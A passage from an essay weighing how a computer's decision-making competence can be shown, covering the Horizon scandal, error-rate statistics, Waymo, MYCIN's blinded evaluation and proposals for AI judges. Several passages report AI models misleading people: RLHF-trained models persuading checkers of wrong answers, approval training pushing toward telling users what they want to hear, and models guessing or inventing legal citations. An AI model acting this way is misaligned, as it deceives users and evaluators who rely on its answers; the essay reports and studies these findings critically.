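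*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) deals more directly with lived experience. The study had four models answer questions as if they belonged to particular groups, covering 16 demographic identities, and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. Some of these people answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The models' answers were often closer to the imagined answers than to those of real members. They also varied less than real members' answers.

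The researchers trace the first problem to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A passage that mentions blindness may well be by a sighted person, so a model trained on text about blind people is trained largely on what sighted people assume about them. That makes it an outsider informed largely by other outsiders, which is not what Moor had in mind. These models are also now several generations old. Even with them, changes in prompting, such as replacing a group's label with a name common in that group, reduced both problems but did not remove them. A gap that shrinks when the prompt is reworded looks more like a fault in how the model uses its information than like the permanent alienness Weizenbaum described.

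Insiders such as social workers can also ask a particular family how it feels about outside carers, a method that neither study tested. A model can ask too, but what it learns will depend on what people are willing to tell it. One social worker interviewed for *Reimagining AI in Social Work* spoke of "how horrible it can feel" to think that a machine is making decisions about you, and people who feel like that may keep things back. Weizenbaum, however, saw people confide in ELIZA, a program that could do nothing with what they said. In a passage from his book quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he describes his surprise at how quickly they became emotionally involved with it and how readily they addressed it in intimate terms.

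## What competence is and what a record can show

Moor defines competence as "the ability to perform at a given level of accomplishment". To apply this definition, one has to name a task and a level. A computer may choose antibiotics as well as a junior doctor but worse than a specialist, and be useless at choosing careers. The definition doesn't depend on how the decision maker works, whether it understands anything or whether anyone ought to obey it, so Moor can treat an outsider's competence as an empirical question.

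Doctors and courts use "competence" in a different sense. A patient is usually considered competent to refuse an operation if they understand the facts, appreciate what those facts mean for their own life, can reason about the options and can express a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that this competence is also tied to a particular decision, but that the verdict has to be yes or no, and that most theories base it on the patient's reasoning, not on the result. An adult who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds can be fully competent. Some theorists think results should count too, and would overrule a depressed patient who has benefited from electroconvulsive treatment before but now refuses it out of irrational fear.

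Moor's kind of competence allows no such latitude. A computer whose patients die needlessly is a poor doctor, even if its reasoning is orderly. The two tests differ because they serve different purposes. The legal test determines whether people keep control over their own care, and the law in many Western countries presumes that adults pass it. Moor's test measures skill at a task, usually one done for somebody else, and he does not presume that a computer passes.

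### Three empirical claims and a proof about programs

Moor claims that a computer's level of ability at an intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter, and that people can gather evidence to determine it. He adds that for most of these activities, nobody yet knows whether computers will one day match or exceed human beings.

He directed the last claim at both enthusiasts and sceptics. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in the visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus had concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought the evidence supported neither forecast. He pointed to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. It was as expert as the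 best chemists on certain families of molecules but a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

The last claim was about what was known in 1979, and it is now out of date. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which gave computers the guarantee against losing that Samuel had lacked. Computers have since matched or passed people at far more than board games, and Dreyfus's forecast was wrong. But the other two claims don't depend on the date, and the rest of Moor's argument relies on those two.

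The halting problem is the best-known case in which a mathematical proof might seem to settle a question about computers' abilities without any evidence. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

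Moor accepts the limit but replies that it seems to bind humans as well. He adds that if someone had to judge whether complicated programs will stop, a computer would make mistakes but would probably do better than a person. So the useful question is how computers compare with people, not whether they have limits. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have disputed that the limit binds humans, arguing that human mathematicians can see truths that no program could prove. Most logicians reject their argument, partly because it requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Moor's point that a computer would probably do better than a person holds regardless of how that dispute is settled.

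In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines that learn moral principles from examples cannot be moral agents. He imagines a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has already decided to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, and it must now work out whether striking is still consistent with these commitments. If the calculation never finishes, the drone carries out its earlier decision and strikes without having reached a new one. Passamonti argues from Turing's result that no checking machine could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a new decision. This disqualifies the drone, he argues, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

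Moor's reply deals with much of this. People freeze or run out of time, contrary to Passamonti's assumption that a human operator "would always decide on a new action". Nobody can guarantee that a given officer won't, so if moral agency required such a guarantee, there would be no moral agents.

The argument also has a technical fault. Turing proved that no single method can determine whether every program stops, but engineers can still prove that a particular program does. They can write the drone's software so that it always stops, by making it abort the strike if it has no answer within two seconds. Passamonti extends his conclusion to neural networks, but a typical network performs a fixed number of operations for each output. He could answer that a drone which aborts because its time has run out hasn't made a moral decision. That may be true, but this objection doesn't depend on the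 halting problem, and it applies equally to a human pilot who follows a standing order to abort when in doubt. Tests can measure how often the drone runs out of time and what it does then, which is what matters to anyone near the airbase.

### Moor's two questions

Since competence is a matter of evidence, Moor thinks people should ask what the nature of a computer's alleged competence is, and how anyone has demonstrated it, whenever the computer makes a decision. He gives no weight to the reply that "the computer says so" until somebody has rigorously tested that competence.

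His example is a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Asking the first question reveals the deception, because the computer's competence was in sorting people by starting date. Managers must have decided that the firm needed layoffs, that a fifth was the right share, and that the newest staff should go. Asking the second question would not have revealed this, because it is easy to demonstrate that the computer sorts dates correctly. Moor also worried about people who deceive nobody but accept a computer's output too uncritically. He pointed out that computers already had a part in decisions about whether to launch nuclear missiles.

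### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The most damaging British example of people failing to ask Moor's questions is Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches, had to make up any shortfall the system showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many who couldn't explain one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. The yearly rate had risen six- or sevenfold, which should have made somebody ask whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new software was at fault. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament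 quashed the convictions in May 2024.

Horizon was at best competent to add up a branch's transactions, and its total could be wrong because of theft, an honest mistake or a bug. It did not decide that anyone was a thief. The prosecutors treated a figure on a screen as proof of a crime, much as the spokesman in Moor's example treated a sorted list as a decision to lay people off.

A good general record would not have justified their confidence either. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce a monthly account and the software gets 99.9% of them right. It still produces 120 wrong accounts a year. Prosecutors see the accounts with shortfalls, which are far more likely to be wrong than accounts in general. A system can therefore be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Moor had warned that a program that generally performs well may have hidden bugs.

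English law made the second question easy to avoid. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred computer-produced documents as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this rule with a presumption that the computer had worked. The Post Office supported the change, and its lawyers, quoted in Computer Weekly, called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

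In theory, a defendant only had to show that the software might have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then had to prove that it hadn't. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes subpostmasters who blamed the system for their shortfalls and could not show that it was at fault. They didn't control the system that held the evidence.

The explanatory statement for an amendment to overturn the presumption says that the presumption contributed to miscarriages of justice, including the Horizon cases (reproduced in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). But going back to the old rule, section 69, may not help. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* argues that this would cause problems of its own and would not resolve those that the Post Office cases exposed.

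The presumption is still law in late 2026. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished it and let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it.

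The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) report that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with interested peers. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft rules would have gone.

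The committee's worry is reasonable, since both fraud trials and speeding cases depend on computers. But an independent body could test a system once and monitor its faults, and many courts could then rely on the results instead of answering Moor's second question afresh in every trial. Germany already does something similar. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that systems there must meet formal test protocols before courts may rely on their output, and that German criminal justice had not "ground to a halt".

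### Clear and fuzzy standards

The evidence that would demonstrate competence depends on the kind of decision. Moor looks first at performance, which provides two kinds of evidence, the decision record (a tally of past correct and incorrect decisions) and the reasons the decision maker gives. The weight of each depends on the standards for the decision.

Clear standards let people classify every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. In Moor's example of betting on a horse to win, whether a bettor routinely picks winners matters much more than whether he can explain his picks. Samuel's checkers program also played under clear standards because, although few single moves are plainly right or wrong, a series of moves either wins the game or doesn't.

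When standards are fuzzy, at least some of the possible decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. Moor mentions choosing a career and grading students. Nobody could count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague could check the reasons for each one. Many decisions fall between the extremes of clear and fuzzy standards. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment in cases handled by MYCIN, a medical program that Moor discusses at length. As standards get fuzzier, a record of past decisions can show less about competence, and the stated reasons matter more.

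Even with clear standards, we still have to decide what record is good enough. Someone who always bets on the favourite will win about one race in three, which sounds skilful, but will lose money over a season. To judge a bettor, we have to compare their record with what a simple rule would have achieved. We need the same comparison when the event is rare. If one insurance claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that approves every claim is right 99% of the time but detects no fraud.

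A single tally also doesn't show which kinds of mistake a program makes. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter, which can delete a genuine message or let junk through. Most people would mind the first mistake more. Many such programs give each item a score and compare it with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so two people can read the same results and set it differently because they disagree about which mistake is worse. A parole board faces the same trade-off between keeping harmless people in prison and releasing dangerous ones. The record can show how many mistakes of each kind a given cut-off would produce, but somebody has to decide how many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

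### How long a clean record must be

Moor was impressed that Samuel's program had beaten a champion, but he wanted a substantial record against varied opponents before calling it competent. He was right to be cautious. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players contesting the world championship and lost all eight, according to *One Jump Ahead* (1997) by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work that later solved checkers.

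Statisticians have a simple rule for what a faultless record can show. Suppose that a decision maker goes wrong in a fraction p of cases, and that the cases are independent of one another. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the largest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance at 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

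p ≈ 3/n

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularized the rule of three among doctors. Under this rule, the 95% upper limit on an error rate is about three divided by the number of cases, if none of them had an error. After 30 operations without a death, a surgeon's true death rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

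The rule assumes that future cases will resemble those already counted. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a home pregnancy test tried out on teenagers and then sold to middle-aged women, for whom its error rates may differ. A change to the software causes a similar problem, because part of the record then comes from an earlier version.

The rule is harder to meet when the error is rare, as in driving, which Moor uses in a thought experiment about overriding computers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses an American rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to go about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover that distance.

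Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about that far. According to its published figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. They were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

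If 55 fewer crashes is a reduction of 95%, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and Waymo's cars had about three. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reasoning that gives the rule of three puts the upper bound for a count of three at just under eight, which is still less than a seventh of 58. Waymo has therefore demonstrated, about as clearly as Moor could have asked, that it is competent at avoiding serious crashes on the kinds of street where it operates. The strength of a record depends on how many cases it contains, not on their share of all the driving in the country, so it doesn't matter that Waymo's total is tiny next to the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

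The record can't yet show the same for deaths, which Waymo's figures don't count separately. Its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The comparison has to count this crash even though the Waymo was stationary, because the human figures include blameless drivers too. With one death in 271 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the recent national average of about 1.2. Waymo would need a total of nearly 400 million miles, with no further deaths, to bring the upper bound below that average. It is reasonable to expect a car that avoids serious injuries to avoid deaths as well, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

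### Formulas and clinicians

Researchers were comparing decision records long before driverless cars, and some of the earliest comparisons were in the fields that Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical formulas. The tasks included predicting how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment and which prisoners would break parole. The professionals judged each case in their heads, while the formula combined a few recorded facts in the same way every time. In all but one or so of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

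Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the formulas and the professionals were about equally accurate. The professionals' experience made no difference to the pattern, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This last result counts against the view that a face-to-face meeting gives a human judge the decisive advantage, although an interview may have purposes other than prediction.

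These formulas were far simpler than any current AI system, so their success is now mainly of historical interest. It still matters to the dispute between Moor and Weizenbaum, because much of the evidence was already in print when they wrote. Moor called it an open question whether computers could match people at most decisions. By then, formulas simple enough to calculate by hand from a table of weights had been matching people for decades at one component of psychiatric and parole decisions.

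That component was prediction, and Moor's first question applies here too. A formula that predicts relapse better than a psychiatrist has demonstrated competence at prediction, but not at choosing a treatment or telling a frightened patient about it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A record can show competence only if it includes outcomes, and some decisions prevent the outcome that would have tested them. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have turned up to court if released, so the judge's mistake may never appear in the record. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid.

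Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. They trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Researchers can easily identify defendants whom judges jailed and the program would have released, but they can't observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. They also can't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file.

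The study used the facts that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Suppose, to use round numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. How each of the lenient judges' 90 behaved after release is known. The program picks the ten riskiest of them, and the study treats those ten as if they had been jailed. The remaining 80 can be compared with the 80 whom the strict judges released, since both groups come from similar sets of 100. The program's 80 missed court less often, because the extra people whom the strict judges jailed were often not the riskiest.

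The study estimated that following the program could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

The comparison can test a program that jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not one that frees people whom even those judges jailed. The study had to estimate how those people would have behaved from similar defendants who went free, so its headline figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. The study also warns that judges may have aims it didn't measure, such as sparing somebody the loss of a job. If so, some of what looks like bad prediction reflects a different goal. There is strong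 evidence that the program ranks defendants by risk better than judges do, but finding out what happens when judges use it would take a trial in real courts.

The problem was worse with Horizon, because the system had helped produce the outcomes in its own record. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, which was more likely to send them to prison. Anyone counting convictions would have taken each of those pleas as another case in which the computer had been right.

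### Counting guesses

Moor divides a record into correct and incorrect decisions, but a decision maker can often say that it doesn't know. A doctor who refers a puzzling patient to a specialist has made neither a correct diagnosis nor an incorrect one. A tally that ignores this will not show the difference between a cautious adviser and a reckless one.

Language models can also decline to answer, but they often guess instead. A tester can measure how often by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly rather than declined.

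To see what this share means for a user, suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. Of the other 30, the first model guesses wrongly on 60% and the second on 10%, and they leave the rest unanswered. Both score 70%, but the first gives 18 wrong answers and the second gives three. Someone who acts on every answer will therefore act on a wrong one about one time in five with the first model and about one time in 25 with the second. Since a wrong answer usually looks like a right one, the user of the first model has to check all 88 answers to find the 18 wrong ones.

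Many tests encourage guessing because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in advance. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and declining scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 90%. With a penalty of one point, the expected score is above zero whenever p is above 50%.

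The right penalty for a wrong guess depends on the task. A wrong guess at a crossword clue does almost no harm, while a wrong guess at a drug dose may kill someone, so the same model with the same record of answers can be competent for the first task and not for the second. Some decisions don't allow anyone to decline. A judge must rule on a bail application however uncertain she is, and a computer in her place would also have to guess.

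## What stated reasons can show when standards are fuzzy

When a professor gives an essay a B, nobody can look up the correct grade. For decisions like this, Moor gives more weight to the decision maker's reasons than to any record.

Weizenbaum's two examples, judging and psychiatry, involve fuzzy standards. If nobody could test competence under such standards, Moor's claim that competence is an empirical matter would fail in the cases Weizenbaum cared about most. Moor's evidence that such tests are possible came from a medical program that could explain its advice.

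### How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. Physicians often have to prescribe before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, and many are not specialists. The program held more than 200 rules taken from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes one of the simpler ones: if an organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the rule supports its conclusion when its conditions definitely hold. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9.

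The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal with its own rules, and the program prompted the physician for any fact it needed that no rule supplied.

This chain of goals made the program's explanations possible. In one sample consultation, the physician types WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and the rule it is trying to apply, which is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain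 and shows that the category is needed to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites another rule. When the physician asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

Moor concludes that a physician could check the program's competence without knowing its overall record. The limits of this check became clear when William Clancey, one of the researchers on the project, tried to use the rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1983) recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program's explanations cited rules without giving the reasons behind them. For example, one rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth,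 but nothing in MYCIN represented this, so the program couldn't justify the rule. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar example, in which a rule recommended two drugs together but didn't include the fact that each strengthens the other's effect. A specialist can supply the missing reason, but a general physician, who needs the advice more, often can't.

Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, so shallow explanations were not unique to the computer. MYCIN's explanations had one great merit because they showed the rules the program had actually used. Physicians could disagree with a rule, but they did not have to wonder whether the program had reached its advice some other way.

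### MYCIN's score in a blinded test

Moor reports that experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the project's own history, describes two early studies that match this figure. In each, experts reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. The result disappointed the team, who had wanted 90% before letting anyone use the program on patients. But they didn't know what score a human specialist would have got. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected much as Weizenbaum might have: "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

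A third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

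| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
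| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best of the faculty was two ratings out of 80, too small to mean anything. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for this disease. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5% in the blinded test, which makes Moor's 75% look better than it does alone. A reader who sees only the 75% will probably think that the program got a quarter of its cases wrong.

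Ten cases are so few that, even with no missed infections, a true miss rate of about 26% remains plausible by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The evaluators were also unreliable. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two evaluators picked at random would agree on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Two people accepting prescriptions at random, at the evaluators' overall rate of about 54%, would agree about half the time. On 15 occasions an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to the one he had recommended. Averaging 80 ratings removes some of this noise, but a single expert's verdict on a single decision was very weak evidence of its quality.

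Moor had said that reasons matter more as standards get fuzzier, and MYCIN could give reasons. Yet the best evidence of its competence came from experts who rated its prescriptions without seeing anyone's reasons. Blinded expert ratings are a substitute for a decision record when nobody can say for certain which decisions were correct. They take a lot of experts' time, and they require a decision that experts can assess from the case file, such as a prescription. A twenty-page judgment consists mostly of reasons, so evaluators could hardly rate it without reading them.

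### What a novice can go on

Most people who take advice from a computer aren't specialists. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their past record. He was writing about people, so the list needs some changes before it applies to machines.

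An argument can convince a novice directly if the novice can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. This is rare because most of the premises belong to the expert's field. Goldman thinks an argument can also work indirectly: if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never answers, the novice may infer that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since a well-coached witness has both. The indirect method is close to useless with a language model, which will produce a prompt, confident rebuttal to a sound objection as readily as to a silly one, so always having an answer is little evidence of knowledge. A novice can still use the direct method for any premise they can check. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, which they could have discovered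 by looking for the cases.

The agreement of other experts helps only if they have formed their opinions with some independence. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X and Y stand for two experts each saying that a claim H is true. Their joint testimony should shift a novice's odds by the factor

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which takes a novice from 50% to 80% confidence. A second, independent endorsement multiplies the odds by four again and takes the novice to 94%. But if the second expert is a disciple who repeats whatever the first says, the second is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false. The second endorsement then leaves the odds unchanged, and the novice should stay at 80%.

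If you ask a language model the same question ten times, the answers are far from independent. Asking ten different models is better, but by less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found on one set of test questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models that chose among the wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time.

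Credentials designed for people are a poor guide to what a program can do. A person who passes a bar examination can usually do many things the examination doesn't test, such as noticing that a client is hiding something. Examiners rely on this connection, which holds because of how people learn. Nobody can assume it holds for a program, which may pass the examination and fail at tasks any trainee can do.

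Goldman's example of interests comes from research on cancer drugs, where 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A computer earns no fee, but the company selling it does. Developers also train language models partly on what users approve of, which can push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. A novice can't easily see this in a single answer.

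The remaining evidence is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. An ordinary person today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A novice can therefore verify an astronomer's skill without learning astronomy. This works at least as well for machines, because a tester can give a program a thousand questions in an afternoon. But it works only for claims that somebody can eventually check, and no later event will show whether the essay deserved a B. When standards are fuzzy, the novice mostly has to depend on other experts, and on whoever arranges for them to judge the machine fairly.

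### Judging a judge by persuasion

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes such an arrangement for courts. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks we should judge a system by its output and ignore its method. He suggests giving the same tasks to a program and to, say, ten average practitioners, then having a panel of experts grade the results without knowing which are the program's. If the program does at least as well as the average practitioner, it is an adequate substitute. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. He points out that the railroad company only needed a drill that could beat the workers it was able to hire, not one that could beat John Henry.

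For judges' rulings on the law, the panel would ask whether each written opinion persuaded them. Volokh prefers this to asking whether the opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about what correctness is, and a single lawyer may think several outcomes defensible. Each evaluator can still say whether an opinion brought them to agree with the result. (For findings of fact he proposes a different test, with recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, which brings back clear standards.)

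The program itself would use the same criterion. In an eviction case, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each side, landlord and tenant, estimate how persuasive each would be, and adopt the more persuasive one.

An obvious worry is that an opinion could manipulate the panel evaluating it. Volokh answers that the panel would consist of retired judges, who have spent decades listening to trained persuaders, and that we can hardly demand more than their acceptance of an opinion's reasoning. But we can also ask whether they accept good reasoning more often than bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained on people's approval of its answers (RLHF), people who checked the answers under time pressure found them more convincing, but the answers were no more often right. On questions about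 long passages, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by about 24%.

Those people had minutes, and they weren't retired judges. But Volokh's design invites the same problem, since a program that picks outcomes by predicted persuasiveness will exploit whatever weaknesses its panel has. His article offers a partial remedy at an earlier stage, when the program only assists a human judge: it drafts an opinion for every possible outcome, and the judge reads them all. The test for AI judges should include this step too, because an evaluator who has just read the best case for the tenant is harder to mislead about the landlord's. The panel would also need the case file, since both drafts could leave out the same awkward fact.

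### Experiments with judges and an ethicist

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal in an international war crimes trial. Its versions differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and in whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which should have made no legal difference. The judges' decisions followed their sympathies and showed no detectable effect of the precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

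They followed this in 2026 with *Silicon Formalism*, in which a newer model, GPT-5, decided which state's law applied in a road accident case that had earlier gone to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

Whether this makes the model the better judge depends on what judges are for. Textualists hold that a judge should apply the words of a law as written. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that they must welcome AI judges or admit that they aren't textualists. He imagines a new country where legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored language model, Judge.AI, applies them and will tell people in advance how it would rule. Someone who thinks judges should sometimes bend a rule to avoid a cruel result will see the same experimental results as evidence of a defect. *Accuracy and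 the Robot Judge* describes how hard it is to pick a metric to show that a computer judge is more accurate, even for bail, because the people affected don't agree on one. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, but they do show that a model can apply the law consistently, which all sides want from a judge most of the time.

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues studied moral advice, where standards are even fuzzier. They had GPT-4o answer dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked members of the American public to rate the model's advice and Appiah's. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

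The raters were novices in Goldman's sense, so the study measured how convincing the advice was to people who had no special means of judging it. Their opinion is useful if good moral advice is advice that helps an ordinary reader think. It is less useful if good advice must lead to the right action, because novices may prefer a model's agreeable answer to a philosopher's true but unwelcome one. A panel of moral philosophers would be better at judging whether advice leads to the right action, though the disagreement among MYCIN's evaluators suggests that the philosophers would disagree too.

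### Whether the reasons drove the decision

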